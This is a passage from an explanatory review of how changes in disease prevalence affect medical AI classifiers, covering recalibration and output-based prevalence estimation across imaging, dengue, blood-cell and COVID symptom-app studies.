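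Researchers can create the opposite problem, inflated sensitivity and specificity, by recruiting people with and without the disease from different places. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a study of a test for bacterial infection that takes infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. It finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, which implies a PPV of 78% at a prevalence of 10%. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which implies a PPV of only 50% at the same prevalence. The first study's patients and controls were easier to tell apart, and adjusting for prevalence with Bayes' rule doesn't correct for that.

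### Imperfect reference tests

Measured error rates can also change even when the classifier and the patients stay the same, if the test that supplies the diagnoses makes mistakes. Sun and colleagues cite a sensitivity of about 70% for PCR early in the pandemic. Suppose that developers measured the example classifier against PCR with that sensitivity, that PCR never gave a false positive, and that its misses were unrelated to the classifier's scores.

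At a prevalence of 20.4%, about 7% of the PCR-negative patients would be infected. The classifier would flag most of them, but the developers would count these as false positives and record a specificity of 85% instead of its true 90%. At a prevalence of 4.8%, 1.5% of PCR-negative patients would be infected, and the measured specificity would be 89%.

The label-shift assumption holds here for true infection but not for PCR results, because the make-up of the PCR-negative group changes with prevalence. A hospital that used the developers' specificity of 85% would expect the classifier to flag 15% of patients if nobody had the disease. The classifier would flag only 13.4%, so the estimated prevalence would be −2.5%.

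False positives from the reference test lower the measured sensitivity instead, mainly when the disease is rare. With a reference test that finds every case but has a specificity of 99%, the classifier's measured sensitivity would be 77% at a prevalence of 20.4% and 68% at 4.8%. Leeflang and colleagues give the general rule that, as prevalence rises, an imperfect reference test causes less underestimation of sensitivity and more of specificity. An imperfect reference test can therefore produce the same pattern as sicker patients and stricter referral. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) calculated the bias for a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, at prevalences from 5% to 30%. The bias in specificity varied slightly more with prevalence than with the accuracy of the reference test.

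### Readers who rarely see the disease

Radiologists tend to miss more disease when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. With the added cases, about 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the same cancers on average. The false alarm rate on the healthy cases was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance.

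The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced the gap. Laboratory search tasks that varied prevalence gave a similar result. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% prevalence, and 30% at 1% prevalence.

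The likely explanation is that readers change their threshold for reporting disease. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work in which changing the prevalence did not affect radiologists' AUROC but shifted their confidence ratings, as if they needed stronger evidence to call a rare disease. The direction of the shift can depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but novices were more inclined to report one.

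Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) added an AI system to this kind of comparison in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They had three radiologists reread 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| New readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
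| New readers with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any consensus discussion | 69% | 96% |

Nobody told the new readers how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised this and lowered their threshold. The readers also lacked earlier images and patient histories, which may explain some of the false alarms. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its advice moved the readers back towards the original results. With that advice, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found.

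Software with a fixed cut-off does not change its threshold when prevalence changes. Its measured accuracy can still change if radiologists supply the reference diagnoses, as in the US veterans' study of haemorrhage software, because a radiologist who misses more disease is a less sensitive reference test. A hospital should also base an output-based estimate on the software's own scores rather than the radiologist's final decision, which may already depend on how common the disease is.

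### When the assumption is reasonable

The label-shift assumption can still be useful. Castro and colleagues describe a sequence in which disease alters the patient's anatomy and the scanner records that anatomy as an image. The assumption holds if neither step changes and patient selection depends only on the diagnosis.

The assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed is safest when developers balanced the training set by discarding healthy patients at random, because those who remain are a representative sample of the healthy group. The assumption is also plausible for a seasonal rise in an infection, provided that the strain, the severity and the rules for ordering scans stay much the same.

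Castro and colleagues use the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease shows in the body. They say that correcting it requires strong assumptions about the form of the change. A shift from severe to mild COVID-19 fits this definition. They also list hospital admission as a kind of selection that produces a pure prevalence shift, but this is true only if admission depends on the diagnosis alone. In practice, it usually depends on how ill the patient is.

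The assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed can fail for the patient population as a whole but hold within narrower groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives an example in which a disease's prevalence changes by different amounts at different ages, while patients of the same age and diagnosis have much the same symptoms as before. A hospital could then estimate prevalence separately for each age group, although each estimate would rest on fewer patients. This would not help if cases had also become milder within each age group.

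### How large a violation does harm

An imperfect correction can still be better than none. In the example, the uncorrected probability for a flagged patient stays at 67% whatever the prevalence. The table compares the true probability with the probability a hospital would get by correcting to the estimated prevalence. The true prevalence is 4.8% in every row.

| Change in the patients | Estimated prevalence | True probability if flagged | Corrected probability |
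|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 29% | 29% |
| All cases mild, sensitivity 60% | 3.4% | 23% | 22% |
| Specificity rises to 92.5% | 1.4% | 35% | 10% |
| Specificity rises to 93% | 0.7% | 37% | 5% |
| Specificity falls to 78.5% | 20.4% | 16% | 67% |

Even if every case is mild, the correction is far better than leaving the probability at 67%. The estimated prevalence is too low and the classifier's old likelihood ratio is too high, but these errors nearly cancel here. The correction helps less for patients without an alarm. Their true probability is 2.2%, and the correction changes the estimate from 5.4% to 0.8%.

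Smaller changes in specificity are enough to do harm. If specificity rises from 90% to 93%, the corrected probability for a flagged patient is about as wrong as the uncorrected one, but in the opposite direction. At about 93.5%, the estimated prevalence reaches zero, and so does every patient's corrected probability. If specificity falls instead, the correction still helps until about 78.5%, where it has no effect. Below that, it raises probabilities that it should lower.

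These limits apply to a large fall in prevalence. A violation that is harmless there can make the correction harmful when prevalence has barely changed. If prevalence stayed at 20.4% and all cases became mild, the classifier's mean prediction would be 17.9% without correction and 14.6% with it. With only mild cases, the correction would bring the mean prediction closer to the true prevalence if the new prevalence were below about 12% or above about 29%, and would move it further away if the new prevalence were between those values.

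## Experiments that change prevalence by resampling medical images

Researchers can rule out such violations by changing the prevalence themselves. They draw test sets from one pool of images with known diagnoses, at whatever prevalence they choose. From a pool of 10,000 X-rays with a prevalence of 20.4%, for example, they could keep all 7,960 healthy images and a random 401 of the 2,040 diseased ones, which gives a prevalence of 4.8%. The remaining diseased images are a random sample of the original ones, so the label-shift assumption holds by construction, and sensitivity and specificity change only by chance.

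Resampling tests whether a correction works when its assumption is true. The experiments are simulations on stored images, and no hospital used the results to treat patients.

### Calibration in 30 imaging tasks

In their 2023 paper, Godau and colleagues applied this design to 30 public classification tasks. The images included X-rays, MRI scans, eye photographs, microscope images, and frames from endoscopy and keyhole surgery. Each dataset held between 1,200 and 121,583 images. Twenty-four tasks had two classes, and the others had up to eight.

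For each task, the researchers trained a neural network on half of the images, used 10% for calibration, and used another 10%, with equal numbers from each class, as a development test set. They simulated deployment by drawing test sets from the remaining 30%. The imbalance ratio of these sets, which is the share of the most common class divided by the share of the rarest, ranged from 1 to 10. For two classes, this means splits from 50:50 to about 91:9.

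The study measured class-wise calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies separately for each class. Without recalibration, the error generally grew as the classes in the test sets became more imbalanced. Temperature scaling alone did not prevent this. Godau and colleagues also tested affine recalibration, which adds a bias term for each class to temperature scaling. When they fitted it with weights for the new prevalence, the error stayed close to zero across the whole range of imbalance. Without those weights, calibration was not consistently good.

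### Why one temperature cannot correct a change in prevalence

With two classes, a network's raw score, z, is the logarithm of the odds it assigns to disease. The prior-shift correction multiplies the odds by a constant, which is the same as adding a constant to their logarithm:

new z = z + log { [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] }

For a fall in prevalence from 20.4% to 4.8%, the constant is −1.63. Temperature scaling replaces z with z/t, which stretches or shrinks the scores but leaves z = 0, a probability of 50%, unchanged. The patient in the earlier example, whose probability should fall from 60% to 23%, would therefore stay above 50% at any positive temperature.

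A temperature that corrects one patient's probability can make another's worse. Suppose a patient's probability is 5.4% at the old prevalence and should be 1.1% at the new, lower one. A temperature of 0.64 makes that correction, but it raises another patient's probability from 60% to 65% when it should fall.

Affine recalibration changes the network's scores z to z/t + b, and the bias term b can supply the missing constant. Godau and colleagues fit t and b on the calibration images by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. They weight each class by its new share divided by its share in the calibration set. Lipton and colleagues use the same kind of weights to retrain the network, whereas affine recalibration adjusts only its scores.

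If the classifier was calibrated at the old prevalence, the fit should return a t of about 1 and a b of about −1.63, which is the prior-shift correction. If the classifier was overconfident, t will exceed 1 and correct the overconfidence too, which the prior-shift formula alone would not do.

### Decisions and expected cost

Godau and colleagues used a metric called expected cost to assess whether better probabilities led to better decisions. For two classes, it is the average cost per patient defined earlier, and for more classes it adds up the cost of every possible confusion between them. They propose calculating it from the error rates on development data and the prevalence expected at the new site. A hospital could then forecast the classifier's performance without local diagnoses, as long as the error rates stay the same.

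Expected cost also gives a decision rule: for each patient, the classifier chooses the class with the lowest expected cost according to the calibrated probabilities. If all errors cost the same, this is the most probable class. On the two-class tasks, recalibrated networks that followed this rule made close to the best decisions possible with their scores. Their expected cost was 25% lower on average than without recalibration. With equal costs, expected cost is the same as the error rate, so a 25% reduction would, for example, lower an error rate of 12% to 9%.

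Equal costs do not suit most diagnostic decisions, however. If disease were the rarer class in a 91:9 test set, the example classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, would misclassify 10.9% of the images. A program that labelled every image disease-free would misclassify only 9.1% and so have the lower expected cost. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier's cost would be 0.25 per patient and the program's 0.82. The 25% improvement therefore means fewer errors but not necessarily less harm, because some of it could have come from missing more disease.

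The metric itself accepts any costs, and the equal ones were a choice for the experiment.

Cut-offs that the researchers had tuned on the balanced development set did not carry over to the unequal sets. A score calibrated at 50% prevalence has to exceed 91% in a 91:9 set before the rarer class becomes the more probable one. Published studies seldom account for this. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers mentioned recalibration and about three quarters reported no decision rule. They assume that the rule in those papers was to pick the class with the highest score.

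### How far validation scores were off

Developers usually report a score from one test set, and readers may assume the classifier will score the same after deployment. To see how wrong this assumption could be, Godau and colleagues compared each network's scores on the balanced development set with its scores at an imbalance ratio of 10. The table gives the largest absolute difference in any task. The maximum possible score is 1.

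| Measure | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 score | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it changes with prevalence even when the error rates do not. For the example classifier, F1 would be 0.84 in a balanced set and 0.57 if 9% of the images showed the disease. The Matthews coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and true classes, also depends on prevalence.

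The larger accuracy gap after recalibration does not mean that recalibration failed, because recalibrating a weak classifier for a 91:9 population pushes it towards putting every image in the more common class. A classifier that did this would have an accuracy of 50% in the balanced set and 91% in the unequal one, a difference of 0.41. Expected cost gave a reliable forecast because it already included the new prevalence.

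### From supplied prevalences to estimated ones

In the main experiments of 2023, the recalibration used the true prevalence of each test set. The researchers then repeated the experiments with slightly wrong values, drawn at random from a normal distribution around the true ones, and the benefits remained. A hospital might estimate its prevalence from medical records or a regional survey.

Random errors around the true prevalence are too high about as often as they are too low, but a miscalibrated classifier can make every estimate from its outputs err in the same direction, as the overconfident one did in the earlier example. The 2023 study shows that the correction tolerates some error in the prevalence, but it did not test whether estimating prevalence from the classifier's outputs keeps the error that small.

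Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*. They again used 30 medical classification tasks, and report that prevalences can be estimated accurately and reliably from data. Their revised procedure uses these estimates to adjust the classifier, without new diagnoses from the deployment site. In the 2023 paper, they had suggested BBSE and the maximum-likelihood estimator as data-driven methods.

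The expected accuracy of a prevalence estimate depends on the number of images. Under the 2023 split, the smallest dataset would leave at most 360 images for deployment and the largest about 36,000. For the example classifier at a prevalence of 9.1%, the confusion-matrix estimator would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 360 images and 0.3 points with 36,000. Even under ideal conditions, a small department could misestimate its prevalence by more than half the true value.

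### Calibrating before estimating

An earlier experiment by Alexandari and colleagues measured how much calibration matters when the prevalence has to be estimated. It used retinal photographs graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The classifier was an existing network from a public competition.

The researchers had 3,514 labelled images, of which 27% showed retinopathy. In each of 100 trials, they set aside 500 to 1,500 images for calibration and resampled the rest to a prevalence of 50% or 10%, keeping the relative shares of the four disease grades the same. Each method then estimated a weight for every grade, defined as the grade's new share divided by its old share. For trials with 1,500 calibration images, the table shows the median squared error in these weights and the median gain in accuracy over the original predictions.

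| Method | Error, prevalence 50% | Error, prevalence 10% | Accuracy gain, prevalence 50% | Accuracy gain, prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no recalibration | 0.197 | 0.057 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature scaling | 0.209 | 0.053 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature and bias | 0.195 | 0.010 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |
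| Confusion matrix, no recalibration | 0.820 | 0.049 | not reported | not reported |
| "Soft" confusion matrix, no recalibration | 0.434 | 0.026 | not reported | not reported |

When retinopathy became rarer, adding a bias term cut the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate to less than a fifth of its original size. The typical error in a weight was still about 0.10, compared with a true weight of 0.37 for each disease grade. When retinopathy became more common, recalibration hardly changed the error, and with only 500 calibration images it made the estimate slightly worse.

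The accuracy gain roughly doubled in both cases, so calibration seems to have improved the correction of individual predictions even where it did not improve the estimate. Part of the gain could also come from recalibration itself, because the gain was measured against the network's original, uncalibrated predictions.

Alexandari and colleagues also tested the adjustment using temperature scaling alone, with the true share of each grade as the old prevalence instead of the mean calibrated output they recommend. This lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points at a prevalence of 50% and by 92 points at 10%, where at most 8% of images could still have been classified correctly. When the calibration included the bias term, the choice of old prevalence made no difference.

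The researchers suspect that small errors in the old share of a rare grade become large when the method divides by that share. A hospital that adjusted a moderately miscalibrated classifier this way could make it useless, even when the label-shift assumption holds perfectly.

Maximum likelihood combined with bias-corrected calibration became the standard baseline for later methods. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports consistently lower errors with a new estimator, but its tests used handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects, not medical images.

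### When correction makes little difference

Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, argue that the prior-shift correction sometimes lowers performance. They used 185,432 cell images from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. They changed the training set rather than the test set, limiting each cell type to between 256 and 16,384 images. This made rare types up to 20 times as common in training as in the tissue, or common types correspondingly rarer.

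The F1 score for a cell type depended mainly on how well the network separated that type from the others. This is plausible, because correcting for prevalence changes the predicted probabilities little when classes are easy to tell apart. If a classifier gives a patient a 99.9% probability of disease at a prevalence of 20.4%, correcting to a prevalence of 4.8% only lowers that probability to 99.5%.

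The study describes separability as 412 times as influential as the mismatch in class shares. That number is the ratio of two regression coefficients, 1.650 and 0.004, for variables with very different ranges. If the coefficients are in the original units, raising the separability score from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise F1 by 0.33, and increasing the mismatch from 1.1-fold to 20-fold would change it by about 0.08, roughly a quarter as much.

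Tachibana and colleagues also propose a separability threshold for deciding when to correct probabilities. It identified the cases that needed correction with an AUROC of 0.61, not far above chance (0.5), so it is weak support for leaving probabilities uncorrected.

Their sampling method also over-represented difficult cells in training. When a cell type had more images than the limit allowed, they first kept the cells that earlier software had misclassified and experts had corrected, then filled the remaining places at random. Resampling guarantees the label-shift assumption only if images are chosen at random within each class, which was not the case here.

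### A prevalence of one in a hundred

In Godau and colleagues' two-class test sets, the rarer class never fell below about 9%, well above the 2.7% prevalence of brain haemorrhage among the US veterans. A 2025 competition, described by Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, tested lower prevalences. Its 11 teams built classifiers for early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer.

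The hidden test set had 26,408 images from 12 hospitals, and 12.2% of the images showed such changes. To imitate routine check-ups, the organisers kept all the healthy images and repeatedly drew enough diseased ones to give a 1 to 100 ratio of diseased to healthy images. The winning team, from the German research centre where Godau and colleagues work, had used affine recalibration for that ratio.

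With the cut-off set to find 90% of diseased images, the winner's PPV fell from 32.0% on the full test set to 3.5% after resampling, and no other team did better. Bayes' rule predicts nearly all of this drop. The result on the full set implies that the classifier flagged about 27% of healthy images, which gives a PPV of 3.3% at the lower prevalence. A PPV of 3.5% means about 28 false alarms for every correct alarm.

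Winning is weak evidence about whether recalibration helps, however, because the organisers ranked teams by their PPV at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, which depends only on how a classifier ranks the images. Affine recalibration of a two-class score does not reorder the images, so it cannot change that PPV. To test recalibration, the competition would have had to score the predicted probabilities or require each team to fix its cut-off in advance.

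Only two of the 11 teams recalibrated their classifiers after training, though that is a larger share than among the 53 earlier papers.

Resampling from one pool leaves out other differences between datasets, which may have affected results in the competition. One team's AUROC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the public training images and fell to 0.771 on a separate development set. A change in prevalence alone would not lower the AUROC. The training images came from two hospitals, and Jaspers and colleagues mention differences between centres and image artefacts that were present in some training images but absent from the test set.

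### Adapting without estimating prevalence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets*, tried to avoid the estimate. They trained a network with several final classifiers, each suited to a population in which a different disease stage was most common. At a new hospital, the method combines the classifiers' outputs with adjustable weights.

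The software chooses the weights without using diagnoses. It makes two altered versions of each scan, for example by rotating it or adding noise, and adjusts the weights until the two versions receive similar predictions. If a combination suits the new population, its predictions should change less under such alterations. The procedure doesn't give the hospital a prevalence estimate to compare with its records.

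The main tests used patients from other hospitals instead of resampled sets. One task was to grade liver fibrosis (scarring) into five stages from CT scans, and the other was to grade COVID-19 severity into six stages.

| Test set | Patients | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis, hospital A | 99 | 52.5% | 61.0% |
| Liver fibrosis, hospital B | 50 | 40.7% | 50.7% |
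| COVID-19 severity | 370 | 36.2% | 40.2% |

The gain at hospital B amounts to five patients. The published standard deviations of about one percentage point measure variation between three training runs and don't include the much larger uncertainty from testing so few patients.

Ma and colleagues attribute the poorer performance at the two outside hospitals in their liver study to label shift. To support this, they resampled the training set until its mix of stages resembled hospital A's, and performance there improved. But their main measure, the Obuchowski index, fell by 12.9% at hospital A and 27.5% at hospital B, and they chose it because differences in class shares do not bias it. If that is right, label shift alone should not have changed the index for an unchanged network. The images or patients probably differed too, and adapting the training set may have compensated for some of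 that difference.

### Changing more than prevalence

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) resampled sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to vary the share of images in each class. In other runs, they varied the mix of scanners, data sources or male and female patients, either alone or together with the class shares.

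One method first tests for a change in the classifier's outputs or in general features of the images. If it finds one, it estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the old images to match. If the features of the resampled and new images then match, it attributes the change to prevalence. It correctly identified pure prevalence shifts in 85% of runs with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. When another change accompanied the prevalence shift, it detected both in 85% of runs with 1,000 images, and averages ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the dataset and the change.

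These percentages are for identifying the type of change, not for estimating prevalence. Identifying the type matters because the corrections rest on opposite assumptions. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a label-shift correction may severely damage calibration if the images have changed instead. The method in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* adjusts scores after a change of scanner, assuming that prevalence has stayed roughly the same.

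Even a mixture of this kind contains only the differences that the researchers chose to vary. A new hospital can add others, as in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*. In that paper's test data, 36 of 78 masses were malignant at Duke University and 27 of 103 at Emory University. Keeping Duke's 42 benign masses and a random 15 of its malignant ones would reproduce Emory's prevalence of 26%.

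The resampled patients would still be Duke's, however, and Emory's patients were younger and more often Black than those in the original training set. If a correction failed on the resampled set, there would be no reason to expect it to work at Emory. Success would show that the calculation and calibration were sound, but the classifier might still score Emory's benign masses differently. Checking this requires diagnoses from Emory's own patients. Godau and colleagues' procedure ends with validation on data from the new site, which they call indispensable.

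## Estimating prevalence from outputs across real populations and scanners

To test output-based prevalence estimation outside resampled image sets, researchers need a classifier's outputs and the true diagnoses for a second population. Lu, Li and Evans (2025) had both for five groups of patients in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*. They estimated the prevalence of dengue, a mosquito-borne viral infection, from the classifier outputs and compared these estimates with the recorded diagnoses. The analysis was retrospective, and no clinic used the predictions.

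### Dengue in five countries

The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It uses only age, white blood cell count and platelet count. Lu and colleagues fitted it to each cohort in turn and applied it to the others.

| Cohort | Patients | Ages | Who entered the study | Share with dengue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2010–2012 | 5,726 | 1–15 | Possible dengue, ill for under 72 hours | 29.7% |
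| Indonesia, 2013–2016 | 1,486 | 1–98 | Fever of at least 38°C | 31.4% |
| Philippines, 2015–2019 | 1,573 | 1–85 | Suspected bloodstream infection, fever for up to 21 days | 16.3% |
| Thailand | 257 | 6 months–15 | Fever for under 72 hours | 60.7% |
| Malaysia, 2018 | 368 | Adults | Possible dengue | 45.4% |

The researchers treated the Thai children's two sets of blood counts, taken two days apart, as separate datasets. This gave 28 pairs of training and test sets from different cohorts. When a model was trained only on children or only on adults and the test cohort included both, they tested it only on patients in the matching age group.

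Lu and colleagues first applied the prior-shift correction using the true prevalence of each test set. The corrected probabilities fitted the diagnoses better in 20 of the 28 pairs, measured by deviance, which is proportional to cross-entropy. If the label-shift assumption held and each model was calibrated on its own cohort, the correction should have helped in every pair, apart from chance variation. A few of the eight failures may be pairs that needed almost no correction, such as Indonesia for training and Vietnam for testing.

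They then estimated the prevalence from the outputs in three ways. The table gives the median of the log ratio, ln(estimated prevalence / true prevalence).

| Estimate | Median log ratio | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion-matrix estimator | 0.244 | 28% too high |
| Maximum-likelihood estimator | 0.184 | 20% too high |
| Mean of the uncorrected probabilities | 0.016 | 2% too high |

Several confusion-matrix estimates of prevalence were below zero or above 100%. Lu and colleagues judged none of the three methods consistently reliable, and all three did particularly badly on the Thai and Malaysian patients.

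Small samples alone cannot explain the impossible values. In cross-validation, the Vietnamese model had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 76%. At those rates, the estimate for 257 Thai children would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Their true prevalence was 60.7%, more than six standard errors below 100%, so an estimate above 100% from that model would almost certainly mean that its error rates had changed.

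### A median error near zero

The plain mean of the uncorrected probabilities performed best, which Lu and colleagues call somewhat surprising. However, a median of signed errors can be close to zero even when every estimate is badly wrong. For example, the median log ratio is zero if half the estimates are double the true prevalence and the rest are half of it.

Such cancellation is likely here because each cohort served as both training set and test set. A model trained on a high-prevalence cohort and tested on a low-prevalence one tends to overestimate prevalence, and it tends to underestimate when the cohorts are swapped.

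A method that ignored the new patients and always returned the training cohort's prevalence would be useless, but its median log ratio over the 28 pairs, without the age limits, would be exactly zero. Its typical error, ignoring direction, would be a factor of about 1.9.

The plain mean behaves partly like this useless method. It moves only a fraction, Δ, of the way from the old prevalence to the new one, as the earlier formula showed. If Δ were 0.3, a model trained in the Philippines would estimate the Thai prevalence at about 30% instead of 61%, and one trained in Thailand would estimate the Philippine prevalence at about 47% instead of 16%. Errors in opposite directions like these can cancel in the median log ratio, so its value of 0.016 is no reason to prefer the plain mean. A median of the absolute log ratios would be more informative.

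The other two estimators should not have this bias towards the old prevalence. Their positive medians suggest that models typically scored the new patients higher than the true prevalence and the old error rates could explain.

### What differed between the cohorts

The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity all changed between the dengue cohorts, so prevalence was not the only difference. A model trained on the earlier Thai samples had an AUROC of 0.82 in its own cohort but 0.55 among Indonesian patients of all ages. At the training cut-offs, sensitivity and specificity were fairly close in most of the original cohorts but far apart in the new ones.

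Age was one cause. Limiting the test patients to matching ages raised the AUROCs and brought sensitivity and specificity closer together, though some large gaps remained. Lu and colleagues suggest these gaps may come from a mismatch between the cut-off and the share of patients with dengue. But a difference in prevalence alone would not cause them, so the patients more likely differed in some other way.

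The Malaysian cohort contained only adults, and the Vietnamese and Thai cohorts contained only children, so Lu and colleagues could not match their ages. Three of the five training sets they tested on Malaysian patients therefore came entirely from children. This may partly explain why the estimates for Malaysia were so poor.

The patients without dengue also differed. In the Philippines, doctors had suspected a bloodstream infection, whereas in Vietnam and Malaysia they had suspected dengue. Bacterial infections and other viral infections can affect white cell counts differently, so a model's false-positive rate may differ between cohorts.

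Blood counts also change during an illness. The later Thai samples had the lowest average white cell and platelet counts of any dataset, and low counts suggest dengue. A classifier would therefore tend to give the same 257 children higher scores two days later, and an output-based prevalence estimate would rise even though the share with dengue stayed at 60.7%. Severity may also have contributed, since 51 of the 156 Thai children with dengue had dengue haemorrhagic fever, a severe form.

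Poor calibration in the original cohorts is a less likely explanation. An ordinary logistic regression gives a mean prediction equal to the prevalence in the data used to fit it, so the models' predictions were at least correct on average in those cohorts.

The models' limited accuracy did increase the error that each violation caused. The Malaysian model had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 64%, so the confusion-matrix estimator divides by 0.36. Each extra percentage point of flagged patients raises the prevalence estimate by 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 for the example classifier used earlier.

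Adding more measurements did not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues also fitted a model with 11 variables, including weight, temperature and vomiting, but its AUROC fell below 0.5 when they trained it in Vietnam and tested it in the Philippines or Malaysia. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with dengue tend to score lower than patients without it, so an outbreak could reduce the number of high scores.

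### Blood cells under a new scanner

The dengue cohorts differed in too many ways to identify the main cause of the failure. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, focused on changes in equipment. They took 15 existing image networks and, without changing them, trained a simple classifier on each one's features to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training images came from a set of 10,298 taken with one model of microscope scanner.

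The test images came from three other public datasets made with different equipment, including a smartphone attached to a microscope. "Prevalence" here means each cell type's share of the images. Sharma and Tapadiva resampled each dataset into six mixes, ranging from equal shares to 80% neutrophils, the most common white cell in normal adult blood. This produced 18 scenarios, with up to 400 cells per draw. The study simulated the changes in prevalence using stored images, but the differences between the datasets were real.

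The main measure was macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the cell types, with rare types counting as much as common ones. Macro-F1 was at least 0.98 on held-out images from the original scanner and 34% to 72% lower on the other datasets. Estimating the new mix of cell types with BBSE and correcting the probabilities lowered macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average and 0.051 at worst. These figures are averages over the 15 networks.

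Sharma and Tapadiva explain that BBSE corrects for the mix of cell types but not for the scanner's effect on the image features. The estimated mix is also unreliable, because it comes from a classifier that no longer works properly. For example, on images from one of the new scanners, a classifier built on DinoBloom-B misclassified 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and correctly identified only 16%.

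In a mix resembling normal blood, 62% of the cells were neutrophils and 30% were lymphocytes. If the classifier still recognised every neutrophil, its mistakes on lymphocytes would raise the share of cells it called neutrophils to about 79%. Correctly labelled lymphocytes would make up only about 5% of all cells. Because the classifier made almost no errors on the original scanner, BBSE's prevalence estimates would be close to these shares. The correction would then make the classifier even less likely to call a cell a lymphocyte, even though it already missed most of them.

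When one type is much more common than the others, even a perfect prior-shift correction can lower macro-F1, because it reduces total errors, sometimes by missing more rare cells. A fall in macro-F1 therefore does not by itself prove that the estimated mix was wrong. But macro-F1 also fell in the three scenarios with equal shares, where this explanation does not apply because no type was more common than the others.

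The study adds that moving predictions towards the estimated majority type can improve balanced accuracy (the average sensitivity over the cell types) while lowering F1 for rare types. It gives no balanced-accuracy figures to support this, and such a move would more often lower sensitivity for rare types. Still, the result in all 18 scenarios applies to macro-F1, and other measures could behave differently.

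A second method in the study gives more direct evidence that the scanner was the problem. It shifts and rescales the new images' features, using averages that give each predicted cell type equal weight. This raised average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, with a mean gain of 0.059, although it lowered the score in 29 of the 270 combinations of network and scenario. When BBSE was added, the mean gain was 0.055, so correcting for the mix of cell types gave no further benefit even after the features had been partly realigned.

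### A symptom app and random-sample surveys

The COVID Symptom Study app, developed by ZOE, estimated COVID-19 prevalence during live use. It used symptoms rather than images, but national surveys provided an unusually good outside check on its estimates. In *Detecting COVID-19 infection hotspots in England using large-scale self-reported data*, Varsavsky, Graham and colleagues (2021) analysed 120 million daily reports that 2.8 million users submitted between March and September 2020.

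One of their estimates used a logistic regression to predict from symptoms whether each user was infected. A positive test overrode the prediction. The researchers counted the positive users and weighted the results by age, area and deprivation to represent the population. This is close to the flagged share, q, without the confusion-matrix correction.

Varsavsky and colleagues compared their symptom-based estimate with two surveys that swabbed random samples of the population, one by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the other called REACT-1. The estimate followed the surveys' trends, including the rise in September 2020, although it rose more sharply than the ONS survey's estimate. It was slightly too high once they allowed for infections without symptoms, which they put at 40–45% of the total.

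This agreement is encouraging because, at a prevalence of 0.5%, wrongly flagging another 0.5% of the population would produce as many false positives as infections. Varsavsky and colleagues warn that the model's performance would vary with other infections that cause similar symptoms, such as influenza. Their comparison ended in September, so it did not test this over a winter.

Their second estimate added swab results, so it did not rely on outputs alone. It also followed the trends but was consistently lower than the other estimates. It adds new cases to the previous day's total and subtracts recoveries, a method that ZOE's *Data update* also describes. If new cases are underestimated, the error carries over into later days.

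*Real-time spatial health surveillance* applied two classifiers to the app's data to identify likely cases. One required a high fever and a persistent cough, and the other was an algorithm that combined several symptoms with age and gender. Their prevalence estimates differed noticeably, and the gap varied over time.

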